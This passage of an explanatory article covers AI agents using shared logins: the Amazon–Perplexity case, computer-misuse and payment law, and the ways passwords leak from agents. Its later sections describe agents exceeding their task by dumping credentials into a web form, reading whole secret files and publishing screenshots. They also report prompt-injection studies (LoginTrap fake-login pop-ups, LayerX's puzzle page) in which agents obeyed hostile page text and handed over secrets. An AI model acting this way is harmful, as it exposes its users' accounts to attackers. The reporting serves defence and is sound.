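Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit on 18 August to rehear the appeal before a larger group of judges. In its petition, Amazon argued that the panel had weakened website owners' ability to set terms for "powerful, fast-evolving, and potentially destructive AI agents", as quoted in MediaPost's *Amazon Presses To Ban Perplexity Shopping Agent* (2026). The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

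The lawsuit continued in Judge Chesney's court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, the latest step reported by early December. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, writes that Amazon now relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that its own servers contradicted. If that statement was about which computers contacted Amazon, the accusation could matter a great deal, because the August ruling rests on that fact. The ruling was also only a prediction about who would win, based on early evidence, and a fuller record could change it.

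Meanwhile, on the evening of 20 September, Amazon began blocking another agent, Meta's assistant Muse, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the product. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that an unauthorised agent was violating the Conditions of Use they had agreed to. Amazon said that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' credentials. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent can use passwords from secure storage without seeing them. That addresses a security concern, but not the objection that Amazon never gave the agent permission to use its site.

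### Breaking the terms of service

The Ninth Circuit noted in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. A customer accepts these terms as a contract when opening an account, so if they forbid agents, using one is a breach of contract. The platform usually responds by closing the account. It could also sue for damages, but the loss from one customer using an agent to buy batteries is too small to justify a lawsuit, and courts don't always enforce terms that a customer had no fair chance to notice.

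Platforms have more reason to sue developers, but a developer may never have accepted the terms. A platform could instead claim that the developer induced customers to break their contracts, or sue for trespass to chattels, which is interference with someone's property, in this case the servers. California's Supreme Court held in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003) that trespass to chattels requires conduct that damages the computer system or impairs its functioning, so a few agent visits that don't strain the system would not be enough.

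These claims can succeed where a CFAA claim fails. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit held that collecting data from public web pages was probably not access without authorisation. But the trial court later found that hiQ, a data company, had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping and by using fake profiles. Ropes & Gray reports that the case ended in a judgment for LinkedIn, including $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban. Amazon has similarly turned to contract law.

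California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act punishes anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer "or causes" someone else's access to it. It defines access more broadly than the federal law, to include causing input to a computer or having it process data, and it allows private suits without the $5,000 minimum. The Ninth Circuit rejected Amazon's claim under this law for the same reason as the federal claim, saying that the law still concerns the person who accesses the computer or causes the access. This is perhaps the least convincing part of the decision, because in ordinary English a server that sends a browser the command to press the order button does cause something to happen on Amazon's computer.

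Even people with a valid login can break the California statute. In *United States v. Christensen* (2015), the Ninth Circuit read another provision of the statute to cover someone who logs in to a database with a working password and then takes or uses the information improperly. After *Van Buren*, federal law would often not cover that conduct.

### When the login belongs to someone else

The August ruling concerned customers who directed an assistant in their own accounts. The court stressed that the Assistant "cannot operate wholly independently" because it needs the user's direction as well as Perplexity's instructions (quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction*). The hypothetical research office from the earlier sections has other kinds of logins. No reported decision applies the ruling to those logins, so what follows is inference from the cases.

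Suppose a researcher uses an agent on their own computer to log into a colleague's journal account. On the court's reasoning, the researcher is accessing the journal's computers with the agent as a tool, and the developer is probably not liable. Whether the researcher has authorisation depends on the colleague and the journal. If the colleague agreed and the journal has never objected, *Power Ventures* suggests this permission is arguably enough to avoid the CFAA, although the journal's terms may well forbid sharing. If the colleague didn't agree, the researcher has nobody's permission. The colleague's login might also open something the researcher's own would not, such as a manager's approval page. *Van Buren* would then count against the researcher, because that page was off limits to them.

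If a former employee has an agent log in with a password from the office's old spreadsheet, the case is close to *Nosal*, and using software instead of typing wouldn't help. The office has the reverse problem, because its staff hold the departed colleague's webmail password. Under the CFAA, they are fairly safe searching the employer's own mail system on its instructions, but not opening a private mailbox without the colleague's permission. Opening the private mailbox may also break the Stored Communications Act, a separate federal law that makes it an offence to access stored messages without authorisation.

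Some developers might register their own account and let their agent use it for many customers. The reasoning that helped Perplexity mostly wouldn't apply, because the customer isn't using their own account and, if the agent runs on the developer's computers, those computers contact the website directly. A court would probably find that the developer accessed the site. The account would authorise the developer at first, but not after the platform closed the account or sent a letter like Facebook's. The developer would also have accepted the terms of service in its own name, so the platform could sue it for breach without arguing about what its customers promised.

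Using a stranger's login carries the most legal risk. An operator who deliberately has an agent log in with a stolen or leaked password is doing roughly what Congress wrote the CFAA to punish. The law is less clear about a login that a volunteer donated to a public list, though a website that deletes such accounts whenever it finds them has made it fairly plain that it forbids them.

This last case is harder because the CFAA requires that someone access the computer intentionally. If the office asks for four articles, the agent might pick the stranger's login from the 40 available. The agent isn't a person under the statute, and the staff may not have known that login was on the list. The argument that the agent is only a tool works best when the user chose the account. If the software chose it, a court might find that no person intended the access, or that handing over the whole list was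 enough to show intent. The Ninth Circuit's decision gives little guidance on which finding is right.

### The United Kingdom and the European Union

Under the United Kingdom's Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits an offence by causing a computer to perform any function with intent to gain access to a program or data, if the access is unauthorised and the person knows it. The offence requires no minimum loss, and the person need not succeed in gaining access. The computer performing the function can be any computer, including the user's own. No British court appears to have ruled on an agent, but a developer in Perplexity's position probably could not defend itself by arguing that its messages reach the platform through the customer's browser, because its servers cause the browser to act. A letter from the platform would also make it hard for the developer to deny knowing about the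 objection.

The dispute would then be about who can authorise access. Under the Act, access is unauthorised if the person has no right to control access of that kind and lacks consent from anyone who does. Amazon controls its servers, but a customer could argue that they control access to their own orders and messages, and so can consent to the agent's access. The Act has no rule for deciding which of them prevails.

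British courts have read authorisation more strictly than the US Supreme Court did in *Van Buren*. In *Allison*, a 1999 extradition case, an American Express employee was able to open customers' accounts but had permission to open only those the company had assigned to her. She opened others and passed on details that accomplices used to take money from cash machines. The House of Lords held that permission to see some data of a certain kind is not permission to see all data of that kind. If an office worker's agent goes from the supplier account's delivery page into its payment records, that access may therefore still be unauthorised even though the website didn't block it.

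In the European Union, a 2013 directive on attacks against information systems requires member states to punish intentional access "without right", at least where the offender gets past a security measure and the case is not minor. Access is without right if neither the system's owner nor another right holder has authorised it and national law doesn't permit it. According to the directive's introductory text, breaching a user policy or terms of service should not lead to criminal liability when the breach is the only reason the access counts as unauthorised. That favours someone who sends an agent into their own account, but not someone who uses a stranger's password.

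National laws still differ. Germany's criminal code punishes a person who overcomes special protection to reach data not intended for them. A customer's order history is intended for the customer, so using an agent to fetch it for them seems unlikely to fall under this offence, but using one to open a former colleague's private mailbox plausibly does. Platforms in Europe can also use contract law. *Ryanair v. PR Aviation* (2015) concerned a price comparison site that took flight data from the airline's website. The EU's Court of Justice held that the EU's database directive does not stop a company from limiting by contract how others use a database that the directive does not protect.

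EU law already overrides the platform's refusal in one industry, banking. Under the second Payment Services Directive, adopted in 2015, a customer can have a licensed or registered firm read their online payment account, and the bank can't demand a contract with that firm first. The firm needs the customer's explicit consent and must identify itself to the bank each time it connects. A web agent that logs in as the customer with a stored password isn't registered and doesn't identify itself, so this right doesn't cover it.

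## What goes wrong when people and agents share one login?

Sharing a login can cause trouble even when everyone has agreed to it, the website allows it and no criminal is involved. Six people and one agent use the research office's supplier account with the same username and password. Suppose the office finds a confirmed order for a centrifuge, charged to the saved card, and nobody remembers placing it.

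### One name in the log

The supplier's log probably has the time of the order, the internet address it came from, the type of browser and the username. None of these identifies who placed the order. The six colleagues share an office connection, so they may well share an address, and an agent running in an ordinary browser on one of their computers leaves much the same record as they do.

The office might be able to narrow this down from its own records. If the agent's framework saved each step, the office can check whether the agent clicked the order button. Some employers monitor logins through a managed browser. Palo Alto Networks' *Analyse Account Usage* describes a screen that lists the people and devices that have logged in to each account and flags accounts with several users. The screen counts only logins made through the company's browser or extension, so it would miss an agent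 running in a developer's cloud. It would show who had logged in on Friday, but not which of them placed the order.

Larger organisations have the same difficulty. *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (Markovic, 2026) reports that agents built by employees inside office software often run on their creator's access. "Your logs show the employee, not the agent," warns Nudge Security, whose customers supplied the data. In *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026), 68% of the 228 IT and security professionals surveyed said their organisation couldn't clearly tell the two apart. In a separate Cloud Security Alliance survey (2026) of 285 such professionals, only 28% could reliably trace agents' actions to a person or system everywhere the agents operated. Aembit and Strata, which sell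 identity software for agents, paid for these surveys and helped write the questions, so the exact percentages deserve some suspicion. The problem itself, however, follows from how logs work.

If an office can't tell who placed a mistaken order through a shared login, it can't fix the cause. Someone should rewrite the agent's instructions if the agent mistook "reorder" for "track order", but that won't help if a colleague clicked the wrong button. Colleagues who weren't involved can't prove it either.

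### Removing one user means changing the password for everyone

The office decides to keep the agent out of the supplier account until it knows more. To do that, it has to change the password, give the new one to six people and update every place the old one is stored. Someone should also sign out all devices, because some websites let devices stay logged in after the password changes. The office should do the same whenever a colleague leaves, but people put it off because it inconveniences everyone who stays.

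If the office changes a shared password but doesn't update the agent's copy, an agent that runs every night may keep trying the old one. Many websites lock an account after several wrong passwords, which also shuts out colleagues who have the right one. Other websites allow only one session at a time, so each new login by the agent or a person signs the other out.

Users can also interfere with each other once they are signed in, because the website treats them as one customer with one basket and one set of settings. An agent that empties the basket before starting its task deletes a colleague's half-finished order. If a colleague changes the delivery address while the agent is checking out, the parcel may go to the wrong building.

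*1Password's research finds AI agent adoption is outpacing governance* (Atwell, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,000 IT, security and software staff at US firms with at least 250 employees. 1Password sells products for managing credentials. In the survey, 38% reported disruptions from problems such as expired or revoked credentials, and 34% reported credentials that stayed active too long or that nobody had changed. These figures cover all accounts that software uses, not just those used by AI agents, but one network administrator described a major outage that began when an agent's credential expired and "nobody knew about it until things broke". When an organisation doesn't know who uses a credential, both changing it and leaving it unchanged can do harm.

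Organizations often fail to plan for ending an agent's access. In the same survey, 40% of developers gave agents access that continued after the task was finished. Only 9% of the companies in a survey by Postman, which sells tools for building APIs, had a process for retiring an agent (Pogorelec, 2026, *AI agent API security hasn't caught up with agents already running*). An agent that nobody uses any more can still hold working credentials (Pogorelec, 2026, *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data*).

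### The agent gets the powers of the most privileged user

A shared account must have every permission that any of its users needs. If six people share a login with an agent and one of them orders equipment, the agent can order it too. The other five people know that ordering isn't their job, but the agent has to be told.

An agent with a list of credentials can do whatever any of the accounts allows, and it can use one account to get into others. Websites usually send password reset links by email, so an agent with access to the former colleague's webmail could take over any account registered to that address, including accounts that aren't on the spreadsheet.

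In the survey that Aembit paid for, 74% of respondents said agents often receive more access than they need. Too much access can cause damage even without an attacker. An IT executive told 1Password that an agent with overly broad permissions had pulled data from the wrong system, and that the company took a while to trace the resulting errors in its reports. Managers may also misjudge the problem. TechFinitive's *Enterprises left exposed by AI agent access, study finds* describes a survey of 202 IT and security leaders by the research firm EMA and Cequence, a security company. Of those leaders, 94% were confident that their agents didn't have too much access, but only 33% limited agents to the permissions the agents needed for their work.

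### A second factor stored beside the password

On many websites, the second factor is a six-digit code from an app on the user's phone. When the user sets this up, the website and the app each store the same secret, which the app usually reads from a QR code. To produce a code, the app combines the secret with the current time, counted in steps of 30 seconds. The website does the same calculation and checks that the codes match. Any program with the secret can produce the right codes, even if it isn't on the user's phone.

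One-time login codes are awkward for a shared account. If the secret that generates them is on one colleague's phone, everyone else has to ask that colleague for a code, and so does an agent running overnight. The easy solution is to paste the secret into the spreadsheet beside the password. The code then no longer shows that whoever is logging in has the phone, and anyone who copies the row has everything needed to log in.

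Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that the password leaks and a separate 1% chance that someone gets hold of the phone. The chance of both is one in 10,000. Storing both secrets in one row raises it to one in 100. The stored secret still stops someone who guessed the password or found it in another website's leak, so switching the second factor off would be worse. When a colleague leaves, though, the office has to replace both this secret and the password, since changing one doesn't change the other.

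### Forty logins in nine places

A rough calculation with assumed numbers illustrates how much risk the spreadsheet itself adds. Suppose there are nine copies of the list: one on each of six laptops, one on a shared drive, one in an old email and one in the agent's working folder. Each copy has a 1% chance of leaking in a year, independently of the others, and whoever gets a copy gets all 40 logins.

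The chance that at least one copy leaks is 1 − 0.99⁹, or about 8.6%, so the office can expect about 3.5 of the 40 accounts to be exposed each year. If it instead kept each login in one separate place with the same 1% risk, it could expect 40 × 0.01, or 0.4, exposed accounts a year.

| Arrangement | Chance of any leak in a year | Accounts exposed by one leak | Expected accounts exposed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
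| 40 logins, each in its own place | 33% | 1 | 0.4 |
| One list, one copy | 1% | 40 | 0.4 |
| One list, nine copies | 8.6% | 40 | 3.5 |

Putting the logins in one list doesn't raise the expected number (middle row). The whole gap between 0.4 and 3.5 comes from the copying. A single list does replace frequent small losses with a rare loss of everything, which may still be worse, because an office can deal with one stolen journal login more easily than with 40 stolen accounts on the same day.

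The gap also depends on the copies leaking independently. If all nine synchronise through one cloud account and can leak only together, the chance falls back to 1% and the gap disappears. If separate storage means a well-protected vault with a 0.1% risk for each login, the expected number of leaked logins there falls to 0.04 and the gap becomes much wider. Old copies matter only while their passwords still work, which is a reason to change passwords, though few offices will change all 40. The 1% is itself a guess, and some copies are far riskier than others because of how passwords leak from agents.

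### How often organisations share credentials with agents

The surveys all show that the practice is common, but their figures differ. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey for Aembit, 43% of organisations used shared service accounts (accounts meant for software) for their agents, and 31% let agents operate under a person's identity. In its survey for Strata, 43% used or planned to use usernames and passwords. Strata's own account leaves out planned use and says that 43% "use" them, which makes the result sound stronger. In Postman's survey of nearly 9,000 developers, architects and executives, three in ten let agents log in with the same credentials as any other program.

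SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* reports survey results that seem to contradict all of this. In the EMA and Cequence survey, only 3% acknowledged that agents share or inherit credentials, while 54.5% said they required and enforced a separate identity for each agent. Another 32.2% said they had such a rule but didn't enforce it consistently. The wording of the questions probably explains much of the difference from the other findings. People asked about company policy may describe the rule and leave out exceptions that they would mention if asked which methods the company uses.

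Most of these figures concern companies' own software, much of which uses API keys, not website passwords. The nearest evidence on ordinary staff is *AI Agents at Work 2026*, a report by Okta, which sells identity software, based on 292 executives and 492 office workers in seven countries. It found that 16% had shared login details or passwords with an AI tool in the previous six months, which would include pasting a password into a chatbot that never logged in anywhere. In 1Password's survey, 19% kept secrets such as API keys in a shared document, spreadsheet or wiki, so the research office's habit isn't unusual even among technical staff.

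It is harder to show that sharing leads to more incidents. Dashlane's *AI has the keys, and organizations are paying the price* (2026) reports that 72% of businesses had an incident related to agents' credentials or access in the past year, but Dashlane sells password managers, and the figure includes no comparison with businesses that don't share. In VentureBeat's *Where enterprise AI agent governance hasn't caught up*, 47 of 74 companies that let agents share credentials had incidents or near misses, compared with 9 of 22 that didn't. With groups this small, a gap that large would appear by chance more than one time in twenty. Companies that share may also run more agents. Postman found this among companies that design their APIs first, which shared credentials more often than others despite being better organised.

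### Who pays when an agent spends too much?

Suppose someone in the United States gives an agent their online banking password and asks it to pay a $90 electricity bill, and the agent pays $900. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act and the detailed rules under it, Regulation E, apply here and limit what a consumer loses to unauthorised transfers. According to eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*, the limit is $50 if the consumer tells the bank within two business days of learning that a card or password has been lost or stolen, and generally $500 after that. A consumer who doesn't report an unauthorised transfer within 60 days of the bank sending the statement can also be liable for later transfers that a report would have prevented.

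The limits don't help if the transfer counts as authorised. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* defines an "access device" as a card, code or other means of access to an account. If the consumer gives it to someone else, that person's transfers count as authorised until the consumer tells the bank to stop accepting them. Under the official commentary, the consumer is "fully liable" even if that person, such as a family member or co-worker, exceeds the authority they were given.

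An AI agent does not fit this wording well, because the regulation defines a person as a human being or an organisation. A bank could argue that the consumer made the payment with a tool, much as the Ninth Circuit reasoned about Perplexity's Assistant under a different statute. It could also argue that the consumer furnished the password to the developer, which is an organisation. Under either argument, the consumer would pay the $900. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), by the law firm Goodwin, calls the matter "largely settled" and says that a user who hands over credentials is generally responsible for what follows, whether the recipient is human or AI.

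That may be too confident. In November 2026 Chargeflow, which sells software for handling payment disputes, found no CFPB guidance on agents, and lawyers in Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expected the question to reach the courts. In *New Reg E Liability* (2026), the law firm Dickinson Bradshaw raises the opposite concern, that banks might end up covering agents' mistakes because they can also be liable for an "incorrect" transfer. A bank that sent exactly the amount the agent typed would have a good argument that the transfer was correct.

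Consumers are better protected if a fraudster got the password. According to CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* (2021), someone tricked into giving away account information has not furnished an access device, and the bank can't hold the consumer's carelessness against them. It is unclear whether this protects a consumer whose agent was tricked.

Banks have begun to state in writing that customers are responsible for their AI agents. PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026) reports this change to the bank's online terms, and *AI Agent Liability*, a blog post by Inteligencia (2026), lists Citi, PNC and Citizens as taking the same position. Such terms can't remove protection that the Act gives, because the Act voids any agreement to waive those rights. They matter most where the law is unclear. In December, PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at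 Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported that regulators were examining whether banks' liability policies were unfair.

Regulation E wouldn't help the research office with its centrifuge, because it covers only accounts held mainly for personal, family or household purposes. Other rules apply if the saved card is a credit card. *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, Mondaq's copy of a Goodwin article, explains that a consumer credit card payment is authorised if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. This arguably includes a payment by an agent that exceeded its instructions. The consumer can still dispute a purchase they haven't accepted. A business would need to check its agreement with the card issuer.

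In the United Kingdom, the Payment Services Regulations 2017 focus more on the individual payment. A payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment, and the customer is liable for at most £35 unless they acted fraudulently or failed to keep their credentials safe, either deliberately or through gross negligence. The EU's second Payment Services Directive has similar rules with a limit of €50. The customer could therefore argue that they consented to a £90 payment but not to a £900 one. The bank could respond that the customer had given the agent authority to pay, or that handing over the password was grossly negligent. No British or EU decision appears to have applied these rules to an AI agent. Chargeflow lists a Treasury consultation on payments by agents.

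Under any of these rules, a dispute may depend on what the customer told the agent to do. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) notes that a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. If a couple and their agent share one bank login, the couple may be unable to show which of the three made a payment.

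## How do passwords leak from an agent?

In the estimate above, every copy of the research office's password list had a 1% chance of leaking in a year. That is probably too low for the agent's copy. An agent copies what it reads, often into logs and files that nobody in the office knows about. It can also type a password into a hostile website, because it can't reliably distinguish its operator's instructions from the text of a page. Once the agent has signed in, an attacker may not need the password to use the account.

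### What the model's servers receive

Suppose the agent opens the spreadsheet at the third step of a 30-step task. The model keeps no memory between steps, so the framework usually sends it the whole context every time. Unless the framework trims that context, it sends all 40 passwords out of the office's computer at each of the 27 remaining steps. They go to the model's developer or to an inference provider, a company that runs models on its own machines for other firms. The recipient may log them, for example to investigate faults or abuse.

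Researchers at Dragos, a company that sells industrial security products, tested whether outsiders see such prompts. They put fake secrets into two million prompts and watched for anyone trying to use them (Moore, *Three breaches, endless leaks*, 2026). The team sent the prompts to widely used AI services between July and November 2026, and each one contained keys, web addresses and passwords that existed nowhere else (Cornelißen, *Dragos*, 2026). An attempt to use one of those passwords therefore meant that someone had read the prompt containing it. The researchers found intruders inside at least three inference providers, none of which knew until Dragos told them. Resellers between customers and providers had also been reading prompts.

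Some of these prompts carried a "zero data retention" setting, according to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*. The setting tells a provider not to keep the prompt, but it offers little protection if an intruder can read the prompt on arrival. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many providers, dropped three of them after the findings came out, Constantin (2026) reports in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*. Cornelißen adds that OpenRouter stopped offering 125 model connections as retention-free and said its own systems were not compromised.

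Dragos has products to sell, but planted secrets are strong evidence, since it is hard to see how else an attacker could have learned them. The experiment doesn't measure how likely an ordinary customer is to be exposed. That depends on which company handles the prompts. An office that deals directly with a large developer may never send anything to the three providers Dragos caught.

### Copies on the user's own computer

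Many agents write memory files, such as daily notes and session archives, so they can resume a job after a restart. moto-westai (2026), a small technical blog, describes secrets found in a daily snapshot and a session archive that an AI assistant wrote in normal use. If an agent reads a settings file while solving a problem, its notes may include the file's contents. So when the research office deletes a login from its spreadsheet, the password may remain in the agent's notes from last month.

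Permission settings can hold passwords too. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, asks before it runs a command, and the user can answer "Yes, and don't ask again". The agent then saves the approved command, including any password typed into it, in a settings file in the project's folder. Anyone who later publishes the folder may publish that file with it. Slashdot's *Claude Code's 'Don't Ask Again' File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026) explains that passwords saved this way have ended up on GitHub, the main site where programmers store and share code.

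The security firm Apiiro searched for such files and found 2,539 distinct secrets in 1,994 public repositories (project folders on GitHub), as Smith (2026) reports in *The Convenience Click That Put 2,539 Secrets on Public GitHub*. Some were in saved chat transcripts or older versions of a project, according to InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026). GitHub keeps those older versions, so deleting the file doesn't remove the password from them.

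TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) describes a scan of roughly 46,500 published software packages. Of these, 428 included the settings file, and 33 of those files, or about one in 13, contained live credentials. The scan was smaller than Apiiro's, but it shows how likely any one file is to leak something, which a total like Apiiro's doesn't.

People also write secrets directly into agents' files. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, counted 24,008 secrets in public configuration files for connecting agents to other services, and confirmed that 2,117 still worked. Radware's *The New .env* examined the instruction files that programmers write for coding agents. In two-thirds of the repositories where such a file leaked a credential, the credential was not in any of the project's other documentation, so checking only those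 documents would have missed it.

All of these counts come from programmers' projects, where publishing a folder is routine. The research office has no reason to put its agent's folder on GitHub, but it might well back the folder up to a shared drive or send it to a consultant when the agent stops working.

### Screenshots

Many web agents work from screenshots, which can show private account details as well as typed passwords. Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*, describes a September 2026 case in which the security firm Glow Labs found more than 13,000 internal images from developers at over 300 organisations. The images included customers' billing records and a withdrawal screen for a financial firm's named client.

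Nobody had attacked these organisations. Programmers had asked their agents to show that a change to a screen worked. The agents worked from a command line, but GitHub let people attach pictures to a proposed change only through a web browser, so some agents put the pictures in a public repository and linked to them. At one software company, more than a dozen agents saved the method for reuse within a week and uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings.

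Glow Labs reproduced the behaviour in a test project with Claude Code running on Opus 5, a recent model, so the weakness isn't limited to old models. It is also hard for an employer to notice, because in 93% of cases the images were in repositories under an employee's own username, outside the company's GitHub account. Heaton (2026), in *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself*, points out that companies' tools for catching leaked passwords check text but not images.

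### Agents that hand over more than the task needs

An agent can also leak passwords by reading out far more than its task requires. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that couldn't find its configuration file during a routine code review. The assistant collected all the variables set on the computer (named values that programs share) and leaked live passwords. Over 10 sessions it repeatedly read entire configuration files, and it later acknowledged leaking production passwords and tokens for human resources systems.

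Reading a whole configuration file for one setting is the same mistake as opening a 40-row spreadsheet for one journal. The repetition is more worrying. Udinmwen attributes it to agents' lack of institutional memory, meaning that a warning given in one session doesn't carry over to the next. A person who had leaked a password would probably be more careful afterwards. The headline identifies the system only as an "AI coding assistant", and 10 sessions with one assistant are weak evidence of how often others would do this. TechRadar also tags the story with AI Scout, a tool for monitoring how staff use AI (Udinmwen, 2026, *Businesses can now see how employees actually use AI*), and its maker, NordLayer, has an obvious interest in such cases.

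Other agents have drawn similar complaints. In *Antigravity agent exposed local secrets and performed unrequested external API calls*, a user of Google's coding agent reports that the agent opened a file of secrets without being asked and printed the tokens in its output.

The clearest example involving a web form comes from Okta. In *Phishing the agent*, Kirk and Daly (2026) tested OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run on various companies' models. If the user allows it, OpenClaw can read files, browse the web and run commands. For one test, they built a website for an imaginary pie business, with an enquiry form that asked for an email address and other routine customer details. The agent's standing instructions mentioned that it could use a credential management tool, but its only task was to fill in the form.

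The agent entered its entire credential store in the email field, separated by commas, including email addresses, passwords, API keys and a GitHub access token. The page contained no trick, and nobody had asked the agent for these credentials.

The agent ran on dolphin-mistral:7b, a small model built without the usual safety restrictions. Leading models would be very unlikely to fill in a form this badly, and the test shouldn't count as evidence about them. But people run small models on their own computers, partly to keep private data off a developer's servers, and in this set-up the agent would have given their passwords to a pie shop.

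In Okta's tests with Claude models, an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to act as an IT helpdesk administrator. It retrieved a Wi-Fi password from the Mac's built-in password store and sent it over the messaging app Telegram. It could do this because the user had earlier clicked "always allow" for some stored items.

In another test, the researchers assumed that an attacker had taken over the Telegram account through which a user controlled an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agent agreed that posting a login token in the chat would be unsafe and displayed it on the computer's screen instead. After a restart, the agent no longer had that conversation in its context, and when the researchers asked for a screenshot, it sent one that showed the token. The request seemed harmless without the earlier conversation, so a model that judges each request separately can miss a leak that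 takes several steps.

Claude models also refused many suspicious requests, and one declined to write code that would have exposed credentials it had in context. Kirk and Daly describe individual tests without success rates, so their results show that these leaks can happen but not how often. Newer models have since overtaken both Sonnet models, but some of the problems lie in OpenClaw itself and would remain with a better model. OpenClaw asked for a password in a Telegram chat without end-to-end encryption, and it can store secrets unencrypted in a configuration file that the agent can read.

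A later test suggests that agents are still poor at protecting confidential information. *AI agents disclose confidential corporate information* (Business Quarter, November 2026) reported that agents using five AI models disclosed it in 87 of 100 simulated business tasks. Cyberhaven, which sells data protection, ran the tests, which covered company information in general. The agents had permission to publish outside the company, which an agent that only fetches articles doesn't need.

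### Why a web page can give an agent orders

An attacker can cause a leak through prompt injection, in which an agent mistakes text in a page or message for an instruction from its operator. A conventional program keeps instructions and data apart, so if a spreadsheet cell contains the words "delete everything", the program only displays them. A language model, however, receives the operator's request, the framework's rules and the text of the page as one sequence, and it interprets all of it in the same way.

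Developers can mark which parts of the input come from the operator and train the model to give them priority. This makes the model less likely to follow instructions on a web page, but it doesn't create the kind of barrier a spreadsheet has. Kirk and Daly note that OWASP, an organisation that publishes security guidance, considers it unclear whether any foolproof defence exists.

An agent can't ignore every instruction on a page, because ordinary websites contain many that it has to follow, such as "Enter your postcode to see delivery times" or "Sign in to continue". The agent must decide which instructions serve its operator's task, and a dishonest page can use exactly the same wording as an honest one.

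### LoginTrap

*LoginTrap*, published in August 2026, measures how well agents make that decision when a page asks them to log in. For the study, researchers at Tongji University copied 80 web pages from travel, shopping, entertainment, information and service sites. They paired these with 1,175 ordinary tasks, such as searching for information or comparing content. They then added a pop-up to each page that presented signing in as necessary to continue. The pop-up could be closed, but its login button led to a fake login page that the researchers controlled.

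An automated process wrote each pop-up from the content of its page, with no information about the agent's task or model. The agents' instructions included made-up personal information, and each agent could take at most five steps. An attack counted as successful only if the agent clicked the fake login and then entered some of that information.

The main test used the Browser Use framework with four models: GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2. On average, agents went to the fake login page in 93% of tasks and gave up information in 86%, so about 92% of the agents that reached the page filled in the form. The others mostly left the form incomplete, stopped early or returned to their original task, and the researchers don't attribute this to the agents detecting the fraud.

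The researchers then kept GPT-4o and compared Browser Use with two other agent designs. Depending on the design, 84% to 94% of agents clicked and 68% to 89% gave up information (79% on average). One design, Skyvern, has a separate component that checks the agent's progress. This checker may have helped the attack, because once logging in was part of the agent's plan, it could help the agent finish.

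*LoginTrap* also reports that every page worked at least once in nine attempts against each of the four models. This adds little to the average success rate, because if each attempt succeeds 86% of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance that all nine fail is about two in a hundred million.

The experiment favoured the attacker in some ways, because the researchers controlled the whole page, the private information was already in the model's context, and nobody was watching. The researchers also tested defences, including warnings in the agent's instructions and supervision of its actions, which reduced the leaks but didn't stop them.

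The 86% figure comes from tests of four older models, so we can't use it to predict how current models would do. Newer models may be better at recognising a suspicious page. They are also better at finishing tasks, and the study found that this can make the attack more reliable. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 were the most consistent at completing the false form once they reached it. Finding out which effect is larger would take a new test.

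The attack also requires the model to have the password. A credential broker that fills in passwords only at the correct web address would not enter one on the fake page, even if the model mistook the page for the real one.

### Using the session instead of the password

Keeping the password from the model doesn't protect an account the agent has already logged into, because the website accepts any request made in that session, including one prompted by a hostile page. Hossen's test agents didn't need to know a password to approve an outsider's access.

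The security company LayerX showed the same thing with products people use. The Next Web's *“BioShocking” tricks AI browsers into leaking your passwords* describes LayerX's test of six AI browsers and extensions: OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity's Comet, Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome, and the smaller Fellou, Genspark and Sigma. LayerX built a page that looked like a puzzle with its own odd rules. The agent accepted these rules, so when the final stage told it to fetch a "code" from another page, it treated this as part of the game.

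That other page was the victim's own GitHub repository, where the browser was already signed in. All six agents copied login details for a remote computer from it and passed them to the attacker, and none flagged this as theft. LayerX used a harmless text file in place of real secrets.

The Next Web's explanation for the BioShocking result is that safety rules work only while the agent treats its actions as real, and fail when a web page leads it to treat them as unreal. That may be right, but the test didn't compare the puzzle with a plain request, so it can't show how much the game contributed. It also gives no success rate for repeated attempts. The attack did work on all six products, which suggests that the weakness wasn't one company's mistake.

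LayerX wants agents to ask the user before copying anything from a signed-in account. A permission request that named the GitHub repository would probably have made the user suspicious, since the user hadn't asked for anything from it. Such a request would be less useful when the agent has a legitimate reason to open the account, because it would look routine.

### The rule that keeps websites apart

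Since 1995, browsers have had a same-origin policy, which normally prevents one website from reading what another shows the user. An origin is the combination of protocol, domain name and port number in a website's address, and code from one origin may not read content from another. If someone has their bank open in one tab and a dubious site in the next, the dubious site can't see their balance.

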